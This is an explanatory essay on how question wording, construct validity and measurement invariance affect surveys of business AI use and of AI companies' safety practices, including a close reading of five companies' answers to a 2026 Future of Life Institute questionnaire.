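The old question could miss a business's use of AI in two ways. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI is using it to produce a service, but the informant might associate "producing" with factories and wrongly answer no. A bakery that uses AI only to write its advertisements would correctly answer no, because advertising is not production. Both would answer yes to the new wording, which corrects the law firm's error but also changes the Bureau's question to include uses like the bakery's.

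Allen notes that the Bureau designed the original question, which asked about production, to capture significant use, and worded it conservatively for that purpose. This means that a low figure was partly intended.

The headline figures can't show how much of the rise comes from widening the question and how much from businesses misreading the old one. Imagine 100 businesses, of which 11 use AI in production and six use it only elsewhere. If two of the 11 misread the old question and say no, and one of the six wrongly says yes, the old question counts 10 businesses and the new one counts 17. Most of that rise comes from widening the question. Now imagine that 15 use AI in production and two use it only elsewhere. If five of the 15 misread the old question and say no, the totals are again 10 and 17, but most of the rise comes from the misreading.

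Researchers could separate the effects by asking the same people both questions. The draft supplement came close, because participants answered the question about production and then ticked functions from a list that included production.

| Uses AI in production? | Functions ticked afterwards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Production | The participant read the first question too narrowly |
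| No | Only others, such as marketing | The participant read it correctly, and the wider question adds a new use |
| Yes | Only others, such as marketing | The participant read the first question too broadly |
| Yes | Production | The two answers agree |

The draft was flawed for this purpose because its first question asked about January, while the list covered the last six months. A business that had stopped using AI in December could therefore give inconsistent answers without misreading either question. The script includes a probe about what period the participant had in mind, which an interviewer could use to sort this out.

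The evidence suggests that much of the rise came from widening the question to cover more uses. In Europe, firms choose from the same list of technologies whatever they use them for, and uses outside production still far outnumber uses within it. The St. Louis Fed's economists attribute the American jump to uses in marketing, administration and finance that the original wording did not cover. Allen's breakdown by industry fits this, because reported use grew proportionally more in manufacturing, where writing and analysis mostly happen outside production, than in professional services such as law and consulting, where they are the product. Reported use rose by 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing, to about two and a half times its previous level, and by 10.6 points, or 47 per cent, in professional services. The larger increase in points among professional firms may include some correction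 of misreadings, but the figures don't show how much.

Rewording a safety questionnaire causes the same problem. If a survey asks about testing "before public release" one year and "before any staff use" the next, some companies will switch from yes to no even if their testing is the same.

### Calling AI "Super Intelligence"

In the autumn of 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, this time because of an executive order rather than interviews. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". On forms sent out from 19 October, the Bureau asked about the use of "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining in brackets that this was formerly called AI. It also replaced the four examples with more concrete ones, such as "virtual SI agents for customer service".

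Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order defines the new term by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Because the wording changed but its official meaning did not, this revision comes closer than the 2025 one to showing the effect of wording alone.

Changing the term from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" seems to have had little effect on the headline figure. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's analysis of the Census data, gives 24.6 per cent for the last survey that used "AI", then 24.2 per cent and 25.0 per cent for the first two that used "Super Intelligence", the second of which covers the two weeks to 1 November 2026. In health care and social assistance, the rate fell by three points when the term changed, from 27.6 to 24.6 per cent, but it had fallen just as far between two surveys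 in January and February, when the wording stayed the same.

The new name might still have led some people who didn't know the term to answer no, while the new examples, such as marketing or forecasting, might have reminded others to answer yes. More people may also be unsure. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported on 3 December that the share who answered "do not know" had reached 13.9 per cent, compared with 10 or 11 per cent in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase, but if it did, anyone who looked only at the share answering yes would miss the effect.

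### How far to trust the interviews

A few interviews can easily miss a problem. Suppose one business in ten would misread a term, and the interviewer always notices when it happens. The chance that *n* randomly chosen participants all read the term correctly is 0.9 to the power *n*, or 59 per cent for five interviews, 21 per cent for 15 and 4 per cent for 30. If only one business in 20 would misread the term, the chance of missing the problem in 30 interviews is still 21 per cent. The Census survey received about 20,000 responses each round in late 2025, so a misreading that rare would affect about a thousand of them. Researchers are more likely to find a misreading if they choose varied participants, provided they guess correctly which kinds of business will read the question differently.

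Researchers may also disagree about what counts as a problem. One might see a participant's hesitation over "business functions" as confusion, and another as ordinary thought. Bavdaž and colleagues cite studies in which different testing methods identified different problems, and acknowledge that any interpretation of the interviews is partly subjective. In one comparison of three teams testing a household survey, the researchers concluded that listening to the recordings again helped greatly in finding problems. The number of problems a team reports therefore depends on how thoroughly it analyses the interviews, as well as on the questions. Bavdaž and colleagues recommend that at least two people analyse the interviews.

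Interviewing and probing can change how participants answer. People tend to think harder in an interview than when filling in a form at work, and they rarely give up halfway. They also learn to expect the probes, so someone who has explained three times how they arrived at an answer will probably take more care over the fourth. Some probes also encourage a particular reply. The Census script includes "Would you like a more detailed definition?", and most people will accept out of politeness, including those who understood the question.

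For these reasons, interviews can make a question look better than it performs in use. Ridolfo and Thompson (2023), in *Conducting Small-Scale Multimethod Questionnaire Evaluation*, describe a case at the US National Agricultural Statistics Service. Users of its figures feared it was counting some grain twice, once in a survey of farms and again in a survey of commercial storage facilities. Researchers interviewed 16 farmers about the farm survey and found no major misunderstanding. The farmers correctly left out grain they had moved to commercial storage.

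The researchers then listened to recordings of 60 real telephone interviews from the same survey. The wording had worked well in the test, but in about half the cases the interviewers substantially changed the question. They skipped between a fifth and a quarter of the questions. In 20 per cent of the interviews from one round and 33 per cent from the other, the farmer never heard key phrases, such as the reference date or the words limiting the question to grain on the farm. Ridolfo and Thompson could not tell whether this had led to wrong answers, because the farmers' replies all sounded plausible.

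Company questionnaires usually arrive in writing, but an employee may reword a question before passing it to a colleague. Dogwood's analyst paraphrased the question in a message to the head of research, who answered the paraphrase. A researcher who tested the question only on the head of research would have shown her the full text and might have found nothing wrong with the question.

There is less evidence on whether revised questions produce more accurate answers. Ridolfo and Thompson cite research showing that cognitive interviews can reliably predict problems in the field. But a question that causes fewer visible problems may still produce wrong answers. Bavdaž and colleagues found few studies that quantified the effects of such testing, and say they based their recommendations partly on judgement. They recommend following the interviews with experiments where possible. Researchers can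 give each of two versions of a question to a random half of the sample to see how much the answers differ. To find out which version is more accurate, they also need something to check the answers against, such as purchase records.

No such check exists for the Census Bureau's new question, but there is an indirect one. The Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared these expectations with what businesses reported six months later. Early expectations were too high. Answers from the third quarter of 2023 implied that the proportion of businesses using AI would grow by more than 25 per cent over the next six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and in the second quarter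 of 2026 just over 21 per cent said that they were. This suggests that businesses now interpret the question in much the same way from one round to the next. It doesn't show that they interpret it as the Census Bureau intends, since a business that overlooks its employees' use of chatbots will leave it out of both answers.

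## Construct validity, or whether the same answer means the same practice

Survey answers can be consistent from one round to the next without measuring what the question was meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading an answer or score as a measure of the intended concept, or construct. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of qualities that can't be observed directly.

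An employer can check a hiring test by comparing people's scores with how well they later do the job. Anxiety has no such obvious yardstick, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a test without one. It imagines a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 a perfect one.) The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Scores should also correlate with social class and career plans if the test measures ambition, and with friends' ratings of how tense a student is if it measures anxiety. Researchers can check both predictions, and each result makes one interpretation more believable than the other.

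There is also no record of how independent an external tester was. When a company says its external testing is independent, the answer might reflect real independence, a large testing budget or a lenient idea of independence. If these answers reflect real independence, testers should sometimes publish findings that the company dislikes, and if they reflect large budgets, the richest companies should be the ones that say yes.

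This works only when people agree on what the construct is. Cronbach and Meehl describe two users of the word "aggressiveness", one who means open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second user that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Suppose every company that answered yes to the question about independent testing turned out to resemble Birch, which pays its testers but leaves them free to publish. A reader who cares about freedom to publish would conclude that the question works, while one who thinks payment destroys independence would conclude that it fails.

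Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, rather than of the test. So Alder's "yes" is good evidence that it hired an outside firm but poor evidence that the firm was independent. Messick applies the same principles to measures of institutions, such as a school's dropout rate, so they extend naturally to companies.

### Five kinds of evidence

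The professional standards for educational and psychological testing, last published in 2014, list five sources of evidence about validity. *Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023) gives examples of each.

Experts provide evidence about content by judging whether the questions cover the construct. Teachers rated more than 1,300 questions for an adult reading test on how well each measured its intended skill, and 73 per cent passed. The rest needed revision or removal.

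Evidence about the response process comes mostly from interviews like those in the previous section. In a study of quality of life, people in Spain and the Netherlands rated the importance of family. Interviewers found that the two groups had different people in mind, because the Spanish word *familia* includes distant relatives while the Dutch *gezin* covers only the nuclear family. Their ratings were therefore not comparable, even though neither question was faulty.

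Researchers can also examine a test's internal structure, meaning how answers to its questions relate to one another. One test of "computational thinking" was based on a theory that the skill had several dimensions, but people's answers pointed to only one.

A fourth kind of evidence is how scores relate to other measures. Scores should correlate strongly with other measures of the same construct and more weakly with measures of different constructs. Among 178 students who took two sets of tests, the two reading tests correlated at around 0.7, as did the two mathematics tests, while reading and mathematics correlated at 0.50 at most.

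*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of evidence to check its own survey questions. The survey covered 203 developers who use coding agents, which are AI programs that write code and can also run commands or open files. The developers reported how much autonomy they gave their agents in each of 11 activities, such as testing or planning, and how often they approved each of seven types of action without looking closely. If both questions had simply measured a relaxed attitude to AI, nearly all the answers should have been correlated. Of the 77 pairings of an activity with a type of action, 48 had a statistically significant correlation, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce, but these correlations were modest, between 0.16 and 0.43. Autonomy in documentation and research had no significant correlation with any of the seven types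 of approval.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the two questions did not measure the same construct. The evidence is reasonable but limited, because there may still be a correlation too weak to detect. The result also shows why surveys should ask about autonomy and approval separately, since a developer who lets an agent write documentation unsupervised may still check every command before it runs.

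The fifth source, the consequences of using the scores, is more controversial, and some specialists would leave it out of validity altogether. For Messick, a harmful consequence counts against a score's validity only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement. If an investor abandons Cedar because it answered no, the harm comes from a flawed question, since Cedar tests exactly as much as Alder. The question would not be at fault if the investor abandoned a company that really does no testing.

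### How a clear question can measure the wrong thing

Suppose a survey asks, "How many outside organisations tested your most capable model before its public release?" Every company could understand the question and count correctly. But a company that gave five firms half a day each would report five, while Birch, whose model was tested by one university laboratory for five weeks, would report one. The answer would be a badly misleading measure of how thorough the testing was.

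Messick describes two ways for a measure to go wrong, and this question has both problems. It is too narrow, because it leaves out the depth and independence of the testing. It also partly measures a company's wealth, which is irrelevant, because a company with more money can hire more firms. His example of the second problem is a test of subject knowledge written in difficult prose, which gives weak readers lower scores than their knowledge deserves. A long safety questionnaire may likewise give a company with no policy staff too low a score. A company can also score too high when a question's wording happens to match its published framework and an employee can copy out the answer.

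Whether a factor is irrelevant depends on the construct being measured. An index of transparency should measure willingness to publish, but in an index of testing, it unfairly raises the scores of companies that publish more.

Questions about "safety practice" are especially likely to draw the same answer from companies whose practices differ, because the phrase can refer to at least four things. A company may commit publicly to testing its models before internal deployment. It may have a written procedure that names the tests and the people responsible for them. Its staff may or may not follow the procedure when a deadline is close. Even if they do, the tests may miss the behaviour that later causes harm. The question "Do you have a written procedure for testing models before internal deployment?" is a good measure of whether the procedure exists, but readers of a ranking usually want to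 know whether staff follow it and whether the tests catch harmful behaviour.

The statement "a human must approve risky actions" can be true of a workflow in which the human barely looks at them. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 63 per cent said that they required approval or warnings before an agent took risky actions, but 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. At least a quarter of the developers must therefore have done both. Quick approval isn't necessarily careless, since it can be sensible for a familiar, low-risk action.

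A survey that measures a plausible substitute for careful practice, such as awareness of risk, can rank groups in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues found that 70 per cent of developers who knew about security incidents involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much and how long people had used agents.

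Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a way to catch such mistakes earlier. They borrow a framework from political science that separates the loose concept people have in mind, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. For external testing, the loose concept includes everything anyone means by an independent test. An explicit definition might be "testing by people who have no financial tie to the company and can publish without its permission". The instrument is the question and its scoring rule, and the measurement is the company's score.

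Separating the definition from the instrument also separates two arguments that people often have at once. Evaluators, companies and campaigners can all debate the definition, including whether a paid tester can be independent. Checking that a question captures the chosen definition is a technical job for survey designers. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. For instance, tests of "mathematical reasoning" start from different ideas of what it is, and some results have tracked how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data.

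Their framework, like most recent work that applies measurement theory to AI, is for evaluating AI systems. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), for example, treats AI models' answers to survey questions as indirect evidence of values, and counts a model's sensitivity to superficial wording as a central threat to validity. Questionnaires for AI companies need the same scrutiny, because the meaning of "independence" is at least as contested as that of "reasoning".

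### Scores that reflect a trait and scores that define one

Wallach and colleagues write that a concept either "causes or is defined by" what researchers observe. Anxiety is supposed to cause all the answers on an anxiety test, so the answers should correlate, and a question that correlates with none of the others probably doesn't belong. Researchers can drop one question from a set of 20 that do belong and still measure anxiety.

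Other scores are defined by their parts and don't measure an underlying trait. A household's cost of living, for example, is the sum of its rent, food, heating and so on. Rent doesn't have to rise with the food bill, and a total that leaves out rent no longer measures the cost of living.

An overall safety score that adds up external testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protection looks much more like a cost-of-living index. A company can be good at one of these and poor at the others, so low correlations between them would not undermine the score. High correlations would not validate it either, because they might only mean that companies with large policy departments do well on everything. Cronbach and Meehl warned that agreement among a test's items supports its validity only if the theory of the construct implies that the items should agree.

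The makers of such a score therefore have to justify their choice of items and how they combined and weighted them. They can't defend the score by showing that its items correlate with each other. They also have to justify adding the items up, because this lets a company make up for having no external testing with an excellent whistleblowing policy.

Even when the items define the total, each answer should still reflect what the company does. For example, its answer about external testing should depend on how much external testing it does.

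### A model of one company's answer

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out the standard model of how an answer depends on the thing it measures. For one question put to several companies, it becomes

reported level = company intercept + loading × true level + error.

- The *reported level* is the answer on the form. Suppose the question is "How extensive is your independent external testing, from 0 to 10?"
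- The *true level* is how extensive the testing really is, on the same scale. Nobody observes it directly.
- The *company intercept* is what the company would report, apart from error, if its true level were zero. A company that reads the question generously has a high intercept.
- The *loading* is the number of points by which the answer rises when the true level rises by one.
- The *error* is everything accidental, such as a slip in adding up or a hurried guess. It varies from one occasion to the next and averages out to zero.

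In the original model, the intercept and loading belong to a group with many members, such as a country's population. Here each company is its own group, because each may interpret the question differently.

Alder and Cedar have identical contracts with the same testing firm, so in this example both have a true level of 4, a loading of 1 and an error of zero. Alder's employee gives generous credit for any outside involvement, so Alder's intercept is 3. Cedar's employee gives none, so Cedar's intercept is 0. Alder reports 3 + 1 × 4 = 7, and Cedar reports 0 + 1 × 4 = 4. The three-point gap comes entirely from how the two employees read the question.

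Differences in loading are harder to notice. Suppose both intercepts are 0 but Cedar's loading is 0.5, because its employee thinks only exceptional testing deserves a high number. When both companies have a true level of 2, they report 2 and 1, which looks like close agreement. When both reach 8, they report 8 and 4. Both have improved by 6 points, but Alder appears to have improved twice as much as Cedar.

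A reader of the survey sees only the answers. If Alder reports 7 and Cedar 4, at least three explanations fit perfectly, even with both loadings fixed at 1 and no error:

| Alder's intercept and true level | Cedar's intercept and true level | Which company tests more? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | 0 + 4 | Neither |
| 0 + 7 | 0 + 4 | Alder |
| 4 + 3 | 0 + 4 | Cedar |

Without those simplifications, each company has an unknown intercept, loading, true level and error. For two companies, that makes eight unknowns and two known numbers, so no statistical method can recover the true levels.

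Collecting more answers from the same companies is of limited help. Averaging forms from ten people at Alder would reduce the error but, as with the paired plant managers, would not remove a misreading they all shared. Asking more questions helps only if Alder rates itself more generously on some than on others. If it adds three points to every answer, its form will look the same as that of a company that adds none but whose testing is three points better.

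### Testing whether groups read questions alike

Measurement invariance means that respondents with the same underlying practice have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Alder and Cedar violate it. Researchers can test for invariance when the groups are large. Leitgöb and colleagues explain the usual method with three statements about immigration that people in Germany and the United States rate from 1 to 7.

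The researchers first check that the three statements measure a single attitude in both countries. This is called configural invariance, and it doesn't yet justify any comparison. Next they test for metric invariance by requiring each statement to have the same loading in both countries. If the model then fits the data nearly as well as before, they can compare how the attitude relates to something else, such as age. Finally they require the intercepts to be equal too. If the model still fits nearly as well, the statements have scalar invariance and the researchers can compare the two countries' average attitudes. A common rule of thumb is that a widely used measure of fit should fall by no more than about 0.01 at each step.

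Comparing levels of practice, as safety rankings do, is valid only with scalar invariance. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)*, which compares US veterans with other patients, explains that without it an item will "yield different mean responses" from people with the same underlying value. Even a questionnaire that passed the tests for it could still mislead, because the tests can't detect a group that rates itself equally generously on every question.

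Social scientists often skip these tests. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a review which found that very few comparative studies in sociology and political science ran them. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) reports that the tests are rare in psychology too, and that violations of invariance are frequent. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. So AI safety questionnaires are not unusual in lacking this evidence, though a psychologist could usually collect it.

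Some methodologists think tests of measurement invariance are given too much weight. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, argue that groups can be meaningfully compared without invariance, although researchers then have to choose among several ways of defining the comparison. *Against the mainstream* contends that groups with very different averages can fail the test because the scale has fixed ends. For example, a company with an intercept of 3 and a true level of 9 should report 12, but the scale stops at 10. If many companies in a group are near the top, their answers will bunch together and their loading will look smaller, even if they read the question the same way as everyone else.

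These are good reasons not to treat a failed test as proof that a comparison is worthless. But they don't justify comparing Alder with Cedar, because the whole gap between the two comes from a difference in interpretation.

### Why nine companies are too few

Only five of the Future of Life Institute's nine companies answered its survey. *Measurement invariance of the inventory of Callous‑Unemotional traits in different age groups*, a German study of children and adolescents, cites a minimum of 200 respondents per group for testing invariance, and its own groups each had about 500 or more. *Chapter 6 Take-Home Message*, a set of teaching notes, says the standard test also needs at least three questions per construct.

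The reason is that the model has to estimate many quantities. In each group, every question has its own intercept, loading and typical size of error, so three questions make nine quantities per group, or 18 for two groups. Five companies answering three questions would supply 15 answers. Nine companies would supply 27, still far too few to estimate 18 quantities with any precision. If each company is its own group, one reply gives no information about how much that company's answers vary by chance.

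Simpler statistics have the same problem. Suppose researchers rank companies on two questions and test whether the rankings are related. By the usual standard, they accept a correlation as real if chance would produce one that strong less than 5 per cent of the time. With 200 companies, a correlation of about 0.14 is enough. With nine, it has to be about 0.7, and with five, the rankings have to match perfectly. The strongest correlation between autonomy and approval in the developer survey was 0.43, which would not have met this standard with nine respondents.

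Yes-or-no answers are worse. Suppose two American and three Chinese companies answer a survey, and both American companies say yes while all three Chinese companies say no. If two yeses were assigned at random among the five companies, both would go to the American companies one time in ten. This is the clearest possible split between the two groups, so no pattern of answers from these five companies could meet the 5 per cent standard.

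A test on so few companies will therefore nearly always fail to find a difference in how they read a question, even if one exists. Such a result is not evidence of invariance.

The aim is to learn about practices, but each answer contains an intercept and an error that nobody can estimate from one form. This problem remains even if the nine companies are not a sample but include every developer of interest. There is then no larger population to make guesses about, and the differences between the answers are facts about what the companies reported, but they may not reflect differences in practice.

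The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's broader survey covers an average of about 270 companies per sector, which is enough in principle to test whether, say, banks and manufacturers interpret a set of questions the same way. If the test showed that they do, that would support comparing the average bank with the average manufacturer, but not one bank with another. And because a language model fills in each form before the company sees it, the test would partly measure how consistently the model reads company documents.

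### What evidence remains for a handful of companies

When samples are too small for some kinds of evidence, Messick advises putting more weight on the others and arguing convincingly that they are enough. With five to nine companies, researchers can interview every informant, so the response process is the obvious place to start. *Necessary but Insufficient* recommends combining invariance tests with online probing, because each has strengths that the other lacks. A small survey can't run the tests, but it can still use the probes, which would show that Alder and Cedar read "independent" differently.

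Outside records can supply the number missing from the model, which is the true level of the practice. If the testing firm's contracts show four days of work for both Alder and Cedar, researchers know that the true levels are equal and can conclude that the gap between 7 and 4 comes from how the two organisations read the question or from error. Records like these exist for some practices, such as the length of an evaluator's access, but hardly at all for others, such as how seriously managers take the results.

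A company's own earlier answers are useful as well. Subtract last year's equation from this year's, and as long as the company reads the question the same way in both years, the intercept disappears:

change in reported level = loading × change in true level + change in error.

If Cedar goes from 4 to 6, its testing has probably become more extensive, however strictly Cedar reads the question. We can't tell how much more, because the loading is still unknown. The reasoning fails if, between the two rounds, a new employee takes over the form, the survey's wording changes, or the company redefines a term in its safety framework.

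Researchers can also ask every company to rate the same invented example, a technique called anchoring vignettes, and see who marks generously.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state how valid a measure was, within limits if necessary, instead of trying to establish that it "is valid", which none of these methods will do for a question. In one of their examples, a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which has nothing to do with creativity as they define it. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the variation in test scores is irrelevant to creativity. The test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, which suggests that at least 36 per cent is relevant. The relevant share is therefore probably between 36 and 84 per cent.

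Readers of a safety survey can set limits in a similar way. Suppose interviews suggest that the most generous company adds at most three points more to its score than the strictest, that loadings are about equal, and that errors are small. A company that reports 9 then almost certainly tests more than one that reports 4, because generosity could explain only three of the five points. The gap between Alder's 7 and Cedar's 4 is within the limit, so the two could be testing equally.

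## How five AI companies read the same survey questions in 2026

Comment boxes on a questionnaire can partly make up for a lack of interviews, because companies sometimes use them to explain an answer or dispute a question. Several companies did so in the survey that the Future of Life Institute emailed to AI companies on 20 April 2026. OpenAI, Z.ai, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta replied, and the institute published the questions and all five sets of answers.

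The Future of Life Institute wants its index to make companies' safety practices "visible and comparable", and parts of the survey are well designed for that. A glossary explains terms such as "covered persons", the people whom a whistleblowing policy protects. The survey also comes with instructions on which policy to describe if a company's policies differ by region. Most questions are multiple choice, usually with room for comments. Companies could skip any question. They could also share the form among colleagues, so several people may have written one company's answers.

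The published table of answers contains some errors. On the question of whether each company released the model version it had tested, OpenAI's answer repeats Google DeepMind's word for word, including the references to Google's models. A comment about Meta's plans for reporting safety concerns appears to be in Anthropic's column. The institute's grading sheets for reviewers, which restate many of the answers company by company, list OpenAI as having released the version it tested and attribute the reporting plans to Meta.

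### Who counts as an independent tester

The institute asked whether each company had commissioned "independent (no financial/governance ties to your company)" organisations to test its model for dangerous capabilities before public release. Four companies said yes and Z.ai said no. In a follow-up question, new in 2026, the institute asked about each tester's ties to the company.

| Company | Outside organisations named | Answer about their ties |
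|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | No financial ties to the first three, and no governance ties to the first six |
| Meta | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | Blank |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Checks testers' independence; pays them, whatever they conclude |
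| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Blank |
| Z.ai | None | Blank |

The wording is awkward because companies usually pay for the tests they commission, and payment is ordinarily a financial tie, so on a strict reading only unpaid testers count. Google DeepMind evidently took "financial ties" to mean ties that could influence the result, since it answered yes and then explained that it pays its testers. That reading is reasonable, and a new Illinois law treats auditors similarly, allowing them to accept a fee as long as it doesn't depend on their findings and neither side has a financial interest in the other. But Cedar, which doubted that a paid firm could be independent, would have answered no in Google DeepMind's place.

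OpenAI's two answers seem to use different standards. It named Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular when asked about independent testers, but left all three off its list of testers with no financial ties. Its answer of yes is still correct if independence requires having no financial ties, because the two government institutes tested GPT-5.5 and OpenAI reports no financial ties to either. OpenAI also gives every tester credits to use its models, but said it does not consider them a financial incentive because testers use them mainly for the evaluations. That seems fair, since testers have to use a model to test it. If the credits did count, however, all of OpenAI's testers would have a financial tie to it.

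Meta's list includes Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in June 2025. Meta also hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer. If Meta still held that stake when Scale tested its model, Scale fails the institute's definition on almost any reading. Meta's "yes" could still be correct, because other organisations on its list may qualify. The follow-up question was the right place to report the stake, but Meta left it blank.

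Apollo Research worked for three of the four companies that said yes. OpenAI reported no governance ties to Apollo but left it off the list of testers without financial ties. Google DeepMind said it checks all its testers for independence and pays for evaluations. Meta listed only the subjects Apollo examined. Apollo may have worked on much the same terms for all three, which its contracts would confirm or rule out. If so, the companies described the same practice in three different ways.

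Readers also cannot compare companies by counting the organisations they named. OpenAI and Meta each listed eight. OpenAI disclosed that one of its eight, the evaluation group METR, had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly. Meta listed four of its eight for "engagements" on biosecurity that included modelling threats, designing experiments and interpreting results, so some may have advised Meta without testing the model. Anthropic named only the UK institute, gave its subject as "cyber" and linked to further documents. According to the grading sheets, the institute also tested the model for signs of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour its developers did not intend.

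Z.ai's "no" probably reflects a real difference in practice, since its GLM-5 technical report gives no details of safety evaluations either. But Z.ai might have left out a test it did not "commission", such as an assessment for a regulator. Asking whether anyone outside the company had tested the model, and on what terms, would help rule this out.

Independence can also include freedom to publish, which the institute asked about separately. OpenAI ticked five of the seven options, including one that lets evaluators publish without the company's approval once the model is out. It explained in a comment that this applies to tests evaluators run on the public model. Findings from before the release fall under a non-disclosure agreement, and evaluators need approval to publish them. The question was in a section on testing before release, but its wording did not repeat that limit. A reader who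 saw only the ticks would think OpenAI's testers had more freedom than Anthropic's, who may publish after the company has reviewed their work. The two arrangements look much more alike once the comment is taken into account.

### Which model the answers describe

For the questions on external testing, the institute told companies to describe their "currently most capable publicly deployed AI model". It then listed a model for each of eight companies, including GPT-5 for OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google DeepMind, although both had released newer models by then. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) lists the same eight companies as participants in the previous edition. The institute's list leaves out Mistral, which joined in 2026, so the institute probably carried the list over by mistake.

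Three companies made clear that they had ignored the survey's list of models. OpenAI wrote about GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind labelled several answers as applying to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic pointed to the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7. Meta and Z.ai didn't name a model in this part of the form. Their answers appear under Muse Spark and GLM-5 in the grading sheets, but the models on the list were Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-4.6. Z.ai's "no" might therefore describe an older model than the one the reviewers were grading. Emailing each company would be enough to find out which model it meant.

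Google DeepMind ran into a similar difficulty with "latest flagship model". The institute asked whether the released version was the same one that had gone through the final round of safety evaluations. Companies that had changed the model afterwards were asked to choose between two answers, depending on whether they had described all the changes in its documentation. Google DeepMind ticked the answer saying that it had, but its comment says that it made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and did not mention them in that model's summary documentation.

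Google DeepMind answered for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it treated as its last new flagship for the purposes of its safety framework. It said that the full report on that model did describe changes made after testing. Its answer is therefore accurate for 3.0 Pro, but the other option fits 3.1 Pro better. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai all said they had released the version they tested, but a company could say this after doing exactly what Google DeepMind did if it didn't count a model with minor changes as a new version. The companies' records of changes to their models would show whether Google DeepMind changed more than the others or just answered more precisely.

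### Protection for whistleblowers

Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing. In one, the institute asked which forms of retaliation a company's policy "explicitly" prohibits and listed seven, from dismissal to legal action against the whistleblower. One company, apparently Anthropic, ticked all seven. OpenAI ticked none and argued in a comment that, despite the question's wording, the law already treats dismissal, demotion and pay cuts as retaliation, so a policy that forbids retaliation covers them. It added that its policy expressly addresses harassment.

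OpenAI has a point, because the question measures how a policy is drafted, and employees under a short policy may have the same protection as those under a long one. But a list helps employees who don't know the law. OpenAI's comment also leaves out three of the seven forms: exclusion from meetings, blacklisting within the industry, and legal action. The company's policy is public, so anyone can check which forms it names. An employment lawyer would have to judge whether the general ban covers the rest.

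The word "full" caused a different problem. The institute asked whether policies protect employees who go to outsiders "(e.g., regulators, accredited journalists, civil-society groups)" when internal channels fail. It listed six conditions, such as an imminent risk of serious harm, and defined "full" as protection under all of them. OpenAI ticked "full" and noted that its policy protects disclosures to any "national, federal, state or local agency" that enforces the law. The note doesn't mention journalists or civil-society groups.

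The tick and the note can both be accurate, because the institute defined "full" by the circumstances of a disclosure, not by who receives it. A policy that protects reports to regulators in every circumstance but never protects reports to journalists arguably qualifies. OpenAI's answer about confidentiality clauses suggests that its policy is closer to this than the tick implies. It said that some of its agreements could restrict public disclosure but make exceptions for reports to regulators.

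One other company ticked "full" without a comment. The table's layout suggests it was Anthropic, though it could have been Meta. In a separate review of whistleblowing policies, the institute scored companies from 0 to 10 on whether they protect responsible disclosure to the media. OpenAI got 5, while Anthropic and Meta both got 0, which is also the score the institute gives when it finds no information. So the institute found nothing to support the broad reading of "full" for either company. The policy's text could show which reading is correct, but Meta has not published its policy, and Anthropic has published only the narrower of its two. Anthropic did not say which of the two its ticks describe.

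Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions by choosing "No changes since last year". The meaning of that answer depends entirely on each company's earlier answers. In the same review, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind's policy an average of 5.6, citing the company's survey answers, and gave Z.ai 0. It is also unclear which earlier survey each company meant. *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records that Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, answered a survey for the July 2025 edition and Google DeepMind did not. Google DeepMind was therefore probably referring to the December edition, while Z.ai could have meant either. This option saves respondents time but carries forward any misreading in the earlier answers, as happened when businesses copied from their previous forms.

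### When a safety framework is "fully" implemented

Companies also reported how much of their safety frameworks they had implemented. "Substantially implemented" meant that most of the framework's safeguards were operating, and "fully implemented" meant that all of them were. Google DeepMind chose "fully", Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially", and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. Z.ai had not published a framework.

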